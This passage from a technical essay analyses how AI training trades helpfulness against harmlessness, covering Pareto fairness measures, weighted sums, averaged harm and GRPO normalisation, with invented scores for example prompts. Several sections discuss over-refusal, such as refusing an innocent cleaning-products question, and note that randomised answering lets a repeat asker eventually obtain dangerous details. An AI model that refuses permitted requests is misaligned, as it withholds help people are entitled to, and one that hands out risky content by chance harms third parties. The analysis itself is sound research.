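An algorithm is fair in this sense if its index stays above some positive number as the rounds go on. Always refusing is unfair, because a person who cares only about helpfulness never gets a nearly optimal response. Ann and Oh's algorithm, MOGRO, draws new weights at random in most rounds, and they prove that this makes it fair under certain assumptions.

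Xu (2026), in *Balanced Sampling in Stochastic Multi-objective Bandits*, returns to even sampling but replaces the variance with a KL divergence. If the front has *m* arms and the learner has pulled arm *i* a total of *N*ᵢ times in *T* rounds, then

unfairness = (1/*m*) Σᵢ log( *T* / (*m* *N*ᵢ) ),

where the sum runs over the arms on the front. This is the divergence from perfectly even sampling to the learner's actual choices. Xu also shows that it splits exactly into two parts:

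unfairness = −log(1 − *B*/*T*) + KL(even sampling ‖ actual shares within the front),

where *B* is the number of dominated choices. Suppose a system answers the pyrotechnics prompt 300 times, with 30 careless answers, 30 full answers, 30 careful partial answers and 210 refusals. The careless answers contribute 0.105 and the excess of refusals contributes 0.450, for a total of 0.555. With 90 of each Pareto optimal response instead, only the 0.105 would remain.

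Xu's algorithm estimates how much each arm would reduce unfairness, accounting for how rarely the learner has pulled it and how likely it is to be on the front. It then picks at random between the two most promising arms. Expected unfairness shrinks as log *T* / *T*, and Xu proves that a method fair across all stable problems cannot generally do better. A problem is stable when small changes in the average scores would not change which arms are on the front. Pareto regret still grows only as log *T*, though the constant may be larger than under methods that ignore balance.

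In one of Xu's simulations, with well-separated arms, Width-guided's unfairness rose from 0.22 after 5,000 rounds to 1.60 after 50,000, as one would expect from an algorithm that commits to a single arm. One version of Xu's method ended at 0.003.

### Alternating between answers and refusals

These measures come from problems such as advertising and recommendation, where variety is clearly useful. It is much less clear that a system should vary its response to the same risky prompt. The table applies each measure to four ways of answering the pyrotechnics prompt 300 times, all of which have zero Pareto regret. The tolerance for effective Pareto fairness is 0.1, and the last column uses Guan and Xu's fairness loss.

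| Behaviour | Variance of counts (lower is fairer) | Effective fairness index (higher is fairer) | Divergence from even sampling (lower is fairer) | Worst-score loss per round (lower is fairer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 20,000 | 0 | Infinite | 0.40 |
| Always give the careful partial answer | 20,000 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |
| Half full answers, half refusals | 5,000 | 0.50 | Infinite | 0.35 |
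| One third of each | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.23 |

The divergence is infinite if the Pareto front contains even one response that the learner never chooses. Xu avoids this by having the learner try every arm twice at the start.

Always giving the careful partial answer is arguably the most balanced behaviour in the table, but it does no better than constant refusal on the first three measures. A system that alternates between full answers and refusals does best on effective Pareto fairness. The careful partial answer does best only on the worst-score loss, because that loss compares the two objectives within each response, while the other measures compare how often the learner picks different responses.

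Giving full answers half the time and refusals the other half averages 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.55 for harmlessness, slightly better than the careful partial answer's 0.5 and 0.5. Alternating would be better if only long-run averages mattered, but a person looking for dangerous information can ask again. A system that gives each of the three responses a third of the time has an 87% chance of giving a full answer at least once in five attempts. A technician with a legitimate reason to ask may also get a refusal purely by chance.

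Even sampling also depends on how many similar responses are on the front. If the candidates included five slightly different refusals, none dominating another, even sampling over all seven Pareto optimal responses would mean refusing 71% of the time. Even sampling is sensitive to near-ties as well. On the recipe prompt, if the refusal scored just 0.001 higher than the good answer on harmlessness, it would join the front, and the system would have to refuse half of all recipe requests. Xu's guarantee excludes this kind of instability. Xu proves that when an arm sits exactly on the boundary, unfairness can shrink more slowly than log *T* / *T*.

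Effective Pareto fairness handles both cases better. Under its tolerance, the good recipe answer is nearly optimal for every set of weights, so a system can always give that answer and get a perfect index of 1. The index also doesn't depend on the number of arms, so extra refusals make no difference. But it still rewards alternation on the pyrotechnics prompt, because people with opposite priorities each need a share of the responses.

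Balance makes more sense across different prompts than across repeated answers to the same one. A system can provide both helpfulness and safety by always answering recipe requests and always refusing the pyrotechnics question, without alternating on either. If the concern is that a response to a risky prompt might do too much harm, a minimum standard for harmlessness addresses it more directly than a quota of refusals.

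## What a weighted sum can select for a single prompt

If both weights are positive, a weighted sum never selects a response when another available response is better on both scores. It can still miss reasonable compromises, and the complaint that weighted sums sacrifice one objective is sometimes true in that sense. How much this matters depends on whether the system may choose its response at random and whether harm can sensibly be averaged.

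### Positive weights never pick a dominated response

Suppose both weights are positive and the system picks the response with the highest weighted sum. No other response can dominate the one it picks:

1. If response *b* dominated the chosen response *a*, then *b* would score at least as high on both objectives and strictly higher on one.
2. With positive weights, *b* would then have a higher weighted sum than *a*.
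3. But *a* has the highest weighted sum, so no such *b* exists.

The chosen response is therefore Pareto optimal and has a Pareto gap of zero for any positive weights. A system that maximises a weighted sum exactly on every prompt has no contextual Pareto regret. It also has no Pareto-violation regret, which a zero gap alone would not guarantee.

A zero weight weakens this result. If the refusal and the good answer to the recipe prompt tie on harmlessness, a system that puts all its weight on harmlessness may give the refusal, even though the good answer dominates it. Qiu and colleagues prove that positive weights lead to Pareto optimal choices, while weights that may be zero guarantee only weak Pareto optimality. A weakly Pareto optimal choice still has a Pareto gap of zero.

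In theory, any positive weight on helpfulness breaks the tie in favour of the good answer, but a very small weight may not be enough when the scores are estimated. A helpfulness weight of 0.001 gives the good recipe answer a lead of only 0.0008, and an error of 0.001 in one harmlessness score would reverse that lead.

### Compromises that no weights select

A response can be Pareto optimal and still never have the highest weighted sum. Let *w* be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − *w* the weight on harmlessness. On the pyrotechnics prompt, the three Pareto optimal responses have these weighted sums:

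- full answer: 0.2 + 0.7*w*
- careful partial answer: 0.5
- refusal: 0.9 − 0.8*w*

As *w* rises, the full answer's weighted sum rises and the refusal's falls. The two are equal, at about 0.527, when *w* is about 0.467. The higher of the two never falls below that value, so the partial answer, whose sum stays at 0.5, is never selected. A developer who raises the helpfulness weight from 0.46 to 0.47 switches the system from always refusing to always answering in full.

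A graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis shows why. The straight line from the refusal to the full answer passes through (0.5, 0.55), just above the partial answer at (0.5, 0.5). Maximising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight line outwards, at a slope set by the weights, until it reaches the last response. The sliding line can stop at a corner of the front but never inside a dent, which is where the partial answer lies. A front with such a dent is called non-convex, or concave.

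A weighted sum can select a partial answer if that answer lies above the line. If the partial answer scored 0.6 on harmlessness instead of 0.5, it would lie above the line and be selected for any helpfulness weight between about 0.43 and 0.5. Real partial answers could fall on either side of the line. Those that recast the request as a safer task, which Uppaal and colleagues found to be unsafe less often, are more likely to lie above it.

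Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, object to weighted sums partly because of such dents. They point out that only the two endpoints of a fully concave front can have the highest weighted sum. They also object that two examples with very different scores can have the same weighted sum, as the partial answer and the refusal do under equal weights. Both objections are sound when the task is to pick individual examples. Their method does this by selecting training examples that lie close to a preferred direction in the space of scores.

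Other papers make the point about dents more broadly. *One Model for All* (2026) says that weighted sums often fail to find solutions in non-convex parts of the front. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex fronts. Both papers are about training language models, which do not make a single fixed choice for each prompt.

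### What random choice changes

A language model gives each response a probability, so its score on a prompt is usually the average score of its responses, weighted by probability. Whether weighted sums can reach every optimum then depends on which policies are allowed. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear scalarisation, which uses a weighted sum, as by far the most popular kind of scalarisation, and treats the question separately for each class of policies.

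If one policy averages (0.9, 0.2) and another averages (0.1, 0.9), choosing between them with a fair coin gives the midpoint, (0.5, 0.55). Other odds give the other points on the line between them. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line between any two of its points. In the example, the set is a triangle with the full answer, the refusal and the careless answer at its corners and the partial answer inside.

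Every point on the outer edge of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum. Qiu and colleagues prove that, when policies may be random, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum for some positive weights. When policies must make fixed choices, any policy that maximises such a sum is still Pareto optimal, but some Pareto optimal policies may not maximise any weighted sum.

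The set of attainable averages is convex, which is easy to see for single replies but less obvious when each action affects which situations come later. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) prove it for that case in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was not convex, and that this belief was the main reason for thinking weighted sums could not find every optimum.

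Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also argue that training creates a highly non-convex relationship between a network's parameters and its scores. This can make good policies hard to find, but it does not by itself make the set of attainable average scores non-convex. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, point out that many problems are non-convex in the original parameters but become convex when restated in other terms, such as how often each action occurs. A particular network might still be unable to produce some mixtures of policies. A developer could achieve those mixtures by training two models and choosing between them at random for each prompt.

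Lu, Wang and colleagues also give a practical reason for adjusting weights during training that does not depend on the shape of the front. They found that some objectives level off early, but fixed weights keep directing training effort to them.

A weighted sum still does not select the partial answer when random choice is allowed. However, the partial answer is no longer Pareto optimal, because an even mix of full answers and refusals is as helpful on average and less harmful. This is the only reason the weighted sum misses nothing on the new Pareto front.

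Weights also give poor control over mixtures. At *w* ≈ 0.467, the full answer, the refusal and every mixture of the two have the same weighted sum, so the weights cannot specify which mixture to use. Qiu and colleagues give the example of two arms worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), where every mixture scores 0.5 under equal weights. Lu, Herman and Yu add that almost all weights lead to a fixed choice, and that a tiny numerical error is enough to move the system off the exceptional weights that allow a mixture.

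### The effective Pareto front

In *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit*, Park, Ann and Oh (2025) define regret to account for random mixtures of arms. They call an arm effective Pareto optimal if no mixture of the other arms dominates it. These arms form the effective Pareto front.

The stricter standard is meant to detect choices that each have a zero gap but add up to a poor total. In one example, two learners pick only Pareto optimal arms for three rounds, but the first ends with total rewards of (1.3, 1.3) and the second with (1.6, 1.7). The first learner twice picked an arm that was on the ordinary front but not on the effective one.

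The effective Pareto gap is the smallest amount that must be added to all of a response's scores before no mixture dominates it. It has a max–min formula like the one for the ordinary gap, with mixtures as the rivals:

effective gap = max over mixtures *m* of min over *i* of [ (average score of *m* on objective *i*) − μᵢ(*a* | *x*) ].

Effective Pareto regret is the sum of these gaps over all rounds. The even mix ties with the partial answer on helpfulness, so its smaller lead is zero. A mix of 53.3% full answers and 46.7% refusals averages about 0.527 on both objectives, 0.027 above the partial answer on each. No other mixture leads the partial answer by more on both objectives, so the partial answer's effective gap is 0.027.

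The smallest loss the partial answer can have under any fixed weights is also 0.527 − 0.5 = 0.027. The two figures match because of the minimax theorem. The ordinary Pareto gap uses whichever weights most favor the chosen response against each rival separately. When the rivals include all mixtures, one set of weights can do this against all of them at once, so the effective gap equals the response's loss under the fixed weights that favor it most.

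Park and colleagues prove that every arm on the effective front has the highest weighted sum for some non-negative weights, and that any arm that is the sole maximiser for some non-negative weights is on the effective front. Apart from ties, the effective front is therefore the set of responses that a weighted sum can select.

Effective Pareto regret therefore cannot show that a weighted sum neglects an objective, because exactly maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives zero regret. If the pyrotechnics prompt comes up 1,000 times, always refusing and always answering in full both have zero regret, while always giving the careful partial answer, a compromise between the two, has a regret of about 27. Park and colleagues' learning algorithm, MOL-TS, samples from its estimate of the effective front, so it would rarely choose the partial answer once it had learned the scores.

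### Whether harm can be averaged

The case against the partial answer depends on averaging harm across responses. Half of the people who ask the pyrotechnics question get a refusal, which scores 0.9 for harmlessness, and half get a full answer, which scores 0.2. The average is 0.55, but nobody receives a response with that score.

*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes two ways to turn several scores into one number. A developer can average each score and then apply a formula to the averages, or apply the formula to each outcome and then average the results. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it can change which policy is best for a nonlinear formula. The formula in the table takes the lower of the two scores.

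| Behaviour | Equal-weight sum, in either order | Lower score of the average outcome | Average of each outcome's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the careful partial answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half full answers, half refusals | 0.525 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 53.3% full answers, 46.7% refusals | 0.527 | 0.527 | 0.153 |

The last mixture is better than the partial answer if the developer averages first, but both mixtures are far worse if the developer judges each response separately.

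Whether to average the rewards before or after applying the formula depends on who experiences the outcomes. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) recommends averaging first when rewards accumulate over many uses, for instance because the same person uses the policy each time. A patient who undergoes a treatment once cares about that one outcome, so the formula should be applied to each outcome before averaging. Dangerous advice seems closer to the medical case, because someone harmed by a full answer doesn't benefit from the system's refusals to other people.

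Averaging harm is not always wrong. If each drop in harmlessness score were proportional to the added damage expected from the response, giving the dangerous response half as often would halve that damage. But graders' scales may not work this way. The drop from 0.5 to 0.2 might represent much more damage than the slightly larger drop from 0.9 to 0.5.

Rescaling the scores can correct for this. If the developer replaces each harmlessness score with its square root, a drop near the bottom of the scale counts for more. The full answer, partial answer and refusal then score about 0.447, 0.707 and 0.949. An even mix of full answers and refusals averages 0.698, slightly less than the partial answer. The partial answer rejoins the effective front, and a weighted sum selects it when the helpfulness weight is in a narrow range, between about 0.38 and 0.39. A dent can therefore be partly a product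 of the scoring scale. Taking square roots does not change the order of the harmlessness scores. Multiplying the scores by a constant would have left the dent in place.

Methods that limit harm directly can have the same weakness if they limit only the average. *Safe RLHF* (2023) aims to maximise helpfulness while keeping responses harmless, but it constrains expected harm because the safety of every possible response is hard to guarantee. In the pyrotechnics example, requiring average harmlessness of at least 0.55 would allow the even mix and forbid always giving the partial answer.

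*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls one pitfall of such constraints "safety compensation." Unlike Safe RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* guarantees that the trained model will probably satisfy its constraint. But a guarantee about an average still allows individual responses to be harmful. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a newer method called RAD constrains the distribution of harm instead of its expected value.

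### The effect of the RLHF penalty

With the RLHF penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(weighted sum / β). Here β is 1/η in the earlier notation, so a larger β means a stronger penalty. The table shows how these probabilities change with the helpfulness weight and β for the pyrotechnics prompt when the reference model gives all four responses the same probability.

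| Helpfulness weight | β | Full answer | Careful partial answer | Refusal | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% | 24% | 54% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 45% | 27% | 27% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 69% | 21% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

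With the stronger penalty, the model shifts gradually from refusals to full answers as the helpfulness weight rises. With the weaker one, it switches almost as suddenly as under exact maximisation. Lu, Herman and Yu recommend adding a similar term, which rewards randomness in the policy. It has the same effect as the RLHF penalty when the reference model gives all responses equal probability. They prove that, with this term, each set of weights leads to a single combination of average scores, which changes continuously with the weights. In their simulated robot tasks, the term made training more stable but lowered final performance when it was too large.

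The penalty also means the earlier proof does not apply to the trained model's individual responses. With a helpfulness weight of 0.6 and a β of 0.1, the model gives the careless answer 1.3% of the time. Since that answer has a Pareto gap of 0.2, the model's expected Pareto regret over 1,000 replies is about 2.5. Its effective Pareto regret is about 9.7, and more than half of that comes from the partial answer.

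The partial answer now has a real chance of appearing, but with a uniform reference it is never the most likely response, because its weighted sum is never the highest. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the partial answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. With a helpfulness weight of 0.6 and β at 0.1, the trained model gives the partial answer 65% of the time and the full answer 31% of the time. With β at 0.01, it almost always gives the full answer. A model that already tends to compromise can keep doing so after training on a weighted sum, but only if the penalty is strong enough.

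### Fixing the weights during training

A developer who trains on one set of weights may later want another. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) examines how well the trained model then performs. If the objective stays the same and the reward model measures it accurately, a model trained with RLHF does at least as well on average as it did before training. But if different weights favour different responses and the RLHF penalty is weak enough, the trained model does strictly worse than an idealised system that keeps every response available and picks the best one after learning which weights apply.

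In the pyrotechnics example, suppose a developer trains a model with a helpfulness weight of 0.6 and β at 0.01, and a hospital that prefers a weight of 0.3 then deploys it. For the hospital, the refusal is worth 0.66 and the full answer 0.41. The model almost always gives the full answer, so the hospital loses 0.25 on each such prompt. Gans calls this kind of loss a "capability tax".

Sampling several responses and choosing among them would not help much, because the model would refuse only about twice in a billion attempts. With β at 0.1, the expected loss without selection is still 0.21, but ten samples would include at least one refusal 62% of the time. Gans therefore suggests a stronger penalty when the objective may change.

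This narrowing of the model's responses is a drawback, but it comes from committing strongly to any one trade-off, and a nonlinear formula fixed in training could cause it too. Gans's alternative has the drawback of generating and scoring many candidates at the time of use, and Gans accepts that building the preferences into training can be better when only a few samples are feasible.

A developer could instead train several models with different weights and let users choose among them. Evenly spaced weights tend to produce unevenly spaced models. Jiang and colleagues measure how far the outcome moves along the front for a small change in the weight. For single replies with a penalty, they derive the formula

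speed = (1/β) × √(*w*² + (1 − *w*)²) × variance of (helpfulness − harmlessness),

where the variance is taken over the model's own responses. Movement is fast when the model divides its probability between responses with opposite strengths, and slow when it nearly always gives the same one. With a uniform reference and β at 0.1 on the pyrotechnics prompt, the outcome moves about 15 times as fast near a helpfulness weight of 0.467 as near 0.9. Several models with weights above 0.8 would behave almost identically.

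SURF, Jiang and colleagues' method, starts with evenly spaced weights and measures the distances between the resulting outcomes. It then moves the weights closer together where the outcomes were far apart, and repeats. They tested it on a small language model that summarised Reddit posts, with summary quality and factual faithfulness as the objectives. With evenly spaced weights, the largest distance between neighbouring outcomes was on average 5.9 times the smallest. SURF reduced this ratio to 2.9, though the result varied widely between runs. Better spacing helps a developer offer distinct choices, but it cannot make a weighted sum favour a response that lies in a dent in the Pareto front.

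### The "scalar fallacy"

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) make one of the strongest versions of the complaint in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*. They call collapsing several values into one weighted total a "scalar fallacy", and argue that it loses information, puts parts of the Pareto front out of reach, and lets high helpfulness make up for a severe safety violation.

Their claim that a weighted sum cannot reach some parts of the front is too strong. They apply it to policies and support it with a 2008 paper by Vamplew and colleagues, one of the works that Lu, Herman and Yu cite for the older belief about irregular shapes. The claim is correct for fixed choices, as the partial answer shows, but false for random policies scored by their averages. The criticism applies to those policies only if each response must be judged separately, a premise that is reasonable for serious harm but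 unrelated to the geometry.

The criticism that a weighted sum loses information is right but limited. Under equal weights, a total of 0.5 could describe either the partial answer or the refusal, and a developer who sees only the total cannot tell which objective scored poorly. But a developer can train on the total and still keep and report the separate scores.

The argument about compensation is the most convincing of the three. Any weighted sum lets extra helpfulness offset extra harm at a fixed rate. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a developer can set that rate so that no gain in helpfulness offsets a large loss of harmlessness. With a helpfulness weight of 0.23, for example, a response whose harmlessness score is 0.3 lower than another's can never win. But the same rate applies to small differences, so a response that is 0.1 less harmless must be at least 0.33 more helpful to win. A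 weighted sum cannot rule out severe harm without also penalizing trivial harm heavily, unless the scores themselves already treat severe harm as disproportionately bad. If a reward model's scores have no upper limit, a high enough helpfulness score can outweigh any violation.

Bao and colleagues also argue that a single trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness makes models swing between unsafe compliance and failure to understand the context. The switch at a weight of 0.467 shows how something similar could happen, but their evidence does not establish that it does. They cite a finding that about 40% of the code written by GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, had exploitable security flaws. In their own pilot test of four models on 91 difficult prompts, only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised and handled the conflict or ambiguity in the prompt. Neither result comes from comparing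 training on a weighted sum with training by any other rule. Poor handling of hard cases could equally come from inaccurate reward models or from too few such cases in the training data.

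## One set of weights across many prompts

Contextual Pareto regret is measured separately for each prompt, so a system can pick a Pareto optimal response every time and still have less total helpfulness and less total harmlessness than another system on the same prompts. Using the same weights on every prompt prevents this, which is useful if totals are the right thing to compare.

### Good choices that add up badly

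The three-round example from Park and colleagues is a case of this. Two learners both had zero Pareto regret, but one totalled (1.3, 1.3) and the other (1.6, 1.7). Restricting both learners to the effective Pareto front would rule out the first learner's two wasteful picks.

That restriction still allows some inconsistencies. Suppose a system receives the pyrotechnics prompt and a second prompt, in which someone about to clean a bathroom asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The second prompt sounds risky but is innocent. In invented scores, a good answer gets 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.85 for harmlessness, and a refusal gets 0.10 and 0.95. The table shows the total scores for four policies, and its last column gives the helpfulness weights that select each policy when the system uses the same weight on both prompts.

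| Pyrotechnics prompt | Cleaning prompt | Total helpfulness | Total harmlessness | Common helpfulness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Answer | 1.85 | 1.05 | Above 0.467 |
| Full answer | Refusal | 1.00 | 1.15 | None |
| Refusal | Answer | 1.05 | 1.75 | 0.105 to 0.467 |
| Refusal | Refusal | 0.20 | 1.85 | Below 0.105 |

All four policies have zero contextual and zero effective Pareto regret. Yet answering the pyrotechnics prompt and refusing the cleaning question is worse on both totals than refusing the first and answering the second. It is also worse than giving the careful partial answer to the pyrotechnics prompt and answering the cleaning question, which has totals of (1.45, 1.35).

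The reverse policy trades the two scores at inconsistent rates. By answering the pyrotechnics prompt in full, it gives up 0.70 of harmlessness to gain 0.80 of helpfulness. By refusing the cleaning question, it gives up 0.85 of helpfulness to gain 0.10 of harmlessness. Together, the trades lower helpfulness by 0.05 and harmlessness by 0.60. The first trade raises the weighted sum only if the helpfulness weight is above 0.467, and the second only if it is below 0.105, so no single weight justifies both.

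Algorithms that choose at random from the front can make this mistake even after they have learned all the scores. MOL-TS, for example, gives every response on its estimated effective front the same chance. On these two prompts, it would answer half the time and refuse half the time, for an average total of (1.025, 1.45). Always refusing the first prompt and answering the second gives (1.05, 1.75), which is higher on both scores.

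Park and colleagues saw a related effect in their simulations, where a simple method earned higher total rewards than a UCB method despite having higher regret on both measures. They suggest that choosing among Pareto optimal arms without a consistent preference lowers the totals, and that steering the choice towards one scalarisation could help.

### Why the weights must be the same

The example illustrates a general result about policies that may choose at random. Take any list of prompts, and add up a policy's average scores over the whole list. If no other policy's total dominates this one, the policy maximises the same weighted sum on every prompt. The proof has three steps:

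1. Random choice makes the set of attainable totals convex, as it does for average scores on a single prompt.
2. An undominated total therefore has the highest possible value of Σₜ [ *w*₁ × helpfulnessₜ + *w*₂ × harmlessnessₜ ] for some positive weights *w*₁ and *w*₂.
3. This sum has one term per prompt, and the system can choose each response freely. If the policy fell short of the best weighted sum on some prompt, changing its response there would raise the total, which contradicts step 2.

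The converse also holds, for the same reason as on a single prompt. If a policy maximises the same weighted sum on every prompt, and all the weights are positive, no other policy's total rewards can dominate its own.

Park and colleagues' theorem linking the effective front to weighted sums covers a single fixed set of arms, so the weights can differ from prompt to prompt. The result for totals is stricter because one set of weights must justify all the responses together.

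Random choice also matters less when there are many prompts. Suppose 100 different risky prompts have the same scores as the pyrotechnics prompt. Giving the careful partial answer to all of them yields a total of (50, 50). Answering 50 in full and refusing the other 50 yields (50, 55), with no randomness on any prompt. The partial answers again have the worse total, but few people would prefer a system that gives out 50 sets of dangerous instructions.

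### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that policies should be judged by their totals, so it is open to the same objection as averaging harm on a single prompt. The objection is weak in the two-prompt example, where the least harmless response scores 0.85 under the better policy and 0.20 under the worse one. It is much stronger when the totals favour a few very harmful responses over many moderately harmful ones. If a developer rescales harmlessness so that severe harm counts for more, the argument for common weights applies to the new totals.

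Adding up scores also assumes that a given difference in score means the same thing on every prompt. Adding a constant to every response's score on one prompt doesn't affect how policies compare, because it changes all their totals equally, but stretching the scale on one prompt can. If a difference of 0.10 in harmlessness on the cleaning prompt represented more harm than a difference of 0.70 on the pyrotechnics prompt, neither of the two mixed policies in the table would dominate the other.

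This is a concern for reward models trained on comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a gap of 0.6 points may reflect a real difference in quality for some responses and mean nothing for others. *GOPO* (2026) addresses this by training on the rank order of the responses to each prompt and ignoring the size of the gaps. But ranks make comparison across prompts even harder. Each of the two example prompts has only an answer and a refusal, so their ranks are identical, even though refusing gains 0.70 of harmlessness on one prompt and only 0.10 on the other.

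The proof also assumes that the system's choices do not affect which prompts arrive. In practice, people rephrase questions after a refusal, and a full answer about a small charge may lead to questions about a larger one. Lu, Herman and Yu's work on convex sets of averages covers such problems, so an undominated long-run total still maximises one weighted sum. But the system has to apply the weights to everything that follows from a response, so the response with the best immediate score may not be the right choice.

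Step 3 also requires the system to choose separately for each prompt, which a language model can do only imperfectly. Its responses all depend on the same parameters, so training it to refuse the pyrotechnics prompt may also make it refuse the cleaning question, which is called over-refusal. Even when the model reaches the highest total it can, it may therefore give some prompts a response that is not the best one under the common weights.

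### Users with different preferences

A more direct reason to vary the weights is that users disagree. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) discusses a system that recommends restaurants. An expensive restaurant with excellent food and a cheap one with decent food can both be Pareto optimal, but they suit different diners. In the paper's model, each user has an average weight for each objective, and an arm's value to the user is the weighted sum of its scores. Regret is the total gap in value between each user's best arm and the arm the system chose.

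They prove that no algorithm can do well for every user if it ignores preferences. When the Pareto front has at least two arms with conflicting strengths, some users' regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. This happens because an arm that is best for some weights is worse than another arm for other weights, and the algorithm cannot distinguish between the two groups of users.

In the harder version of their problem, the system never sees the weights. It sees only a score for each objective and an overall rating, as in a hotel survey. Their algorithm, PRUCB-HP, does the following for each user in each round:

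1. It estimates the user's weights from past scores and overall ratings. Ratings of high-scoring arms count for less, because random changes in a user's preferences affect those ratings more.
2. It estimates each arm's average scores from all users' experiences.
3. It calculates each arm's estimated value to this user, then adds one bonus for uncertainty about the arm's scores and another for how much the arm could reveal about the user's weights.
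4. It picks the arm with the highest result.

The second bonus is needed because ratings of good arms can reveal little about the weights. In a small example with true weights of (0.5, 0.5), ordinary regression estimated (0.44, 0.57) from 80 ratings of a bad arm, but (0.23, 0.77) from 80 ratings of a good arm.

According to Cao and colleagues, the algorithm's regret in long runs grows roughly as *D*√*T*, where *D* is the number of objectives. If users reveal their weights after each choice, a simpler version that averages those weights has regret that grows only as log *T*. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, the regret of every method that ignored preferences grew linearly.

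An AI that chooses each response by the user's own weights can produce a dominated total without making a mistake. Suppose the person who asks the pyrotechnics question has a helpfulness weight of 0.6, and the person who asks about cleaning products has a weight of 0.05. The first values the full answer at 0.62 and the refusal at 0.42. The second values the refusal at 0.91 and the answer at 0.86. Giving each person the response they prefer produces the worse policy from the table, but switching to the better policy would give both a response they value less. Gans cites differences between users as one reason to leave such trade-offs until a model is in use.

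The restaurant case does not fully carry over to safety, because a user who ignores harmlessness may put other people at risk, while a diner who ignores price spends their own money. Cao and colleagues also assume that users' preferences are independent of the arms' scores. That assumption could easily fail for a risky prompt, because the person who wants no weight on harmlessness may be the one most likely to misuse the answer. It seems reasonable to let users decide how much risk to accept for themselves, but not how much weight the system gives to preventing harm to others.

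### Harm that the score does not capture

Weights may also need to vary if the harmlessness score does not reflect how serious the harm would be. A grader might give 0.2 both to an insulting joke and to instructions that could injure someone. The developer can correct this by multiplying harmlessness by a severity factor for each prompt:

*w*₁ × helpfulness + *w*₂ × severity × harmlessness.

With a helpfulness weight of 0.6 and no correction for severity, the system answers the pyrotechnics prompt in full. With a severity factor of 3, the refusal scores 1.14, the careful partial answer 0.90 and the full answer 0.78, so the system refuses. On this prompt, the factor has the same effect as lowering the helpfulness weight to one third. This is consistent with the argument for common weights, because the developer still uses one set of weights, applied to a better measure of harm.

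Some recent training methods make a cruder adjustment, varying the reward by category of prompt. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores responses for safety, utility and honesty. On harmful prompts it gives safety priority, and on benign prompts it uses a minimum so that a safe but useless reply cannot get a high reward. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewards a model for recognising harmful intent early in its reasoning, but only on harmful prompts. On benign prompts it rewards the model for refusing less.

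Both methods depend on putting each prompt in the right category. If a developer labels the cleaning question harmful, training pushes the model to give up 0.85 of helpfulness for 0.10 of harmlessness. If the developer also labels the pyrotechnics prompt benign, a reward for not refusing favours the full answer, and the two errors together produce the worse policy.

### Normalising rewards prompt by prompt

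Training methods can also change the weights unintentionally. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning method for language models, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

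With two rewards, a developer can normalise the weighted sum, *R*:

advantage = (*R* − average *R*) / σ(*R*),

or normalise each reward separately and then combine them:

advantage = *w*₁ × (helpfulness − average) / σ(helpfulness) + *w*₂ × (harmlessness − average) / σ(harmlessness).

Here σ is the standard deviation within the group. As Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO*, normalising the sum applies the same factor to every response to a prompt, so the relative weights don't change. The responses also keep the order the weighted sum gives them.

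Separate normalisation divides each objective's weight by a different number, which changes from prompt to prompt. *DVAO* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that a score's influence on the advantage scales with its weight divided by the score's standard deviation within the group of responses. An objective therefore gets a large effective weight when the responses barely differ on it.

The table normalises the two example prompts separately, with a nominal helpfulness weight of 0.46. The pyrotechnics group contains each of the four original responses once, and the cleaning group contains two answers and two refusals.

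| Prompt | σ(helpfulness) | σ(harmlessness) | Effective helpfulness weight | Highest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrotechnics | 0.296 | 0.311 | 0.473 | Full answer |
| Cleaning | 0.425 | 0.050 | 0.091 | Refusal |

A common weight of 0.46 selects the better policy when the developer normalises only the sum. Normalising each reward separately moves the effective weight above 0.467 on one prompt and below 0.105 on the other, so it favours a pair of choices that no common weight would produce. These rankings apply to one round of training and would shift as the model's responses changed. If every group contained only full answers and refusals, their ranking would flip at a nominal weight of 0.5 on both prompts. The model would then learn to answer both prompts or refuse both, whatever the weight.

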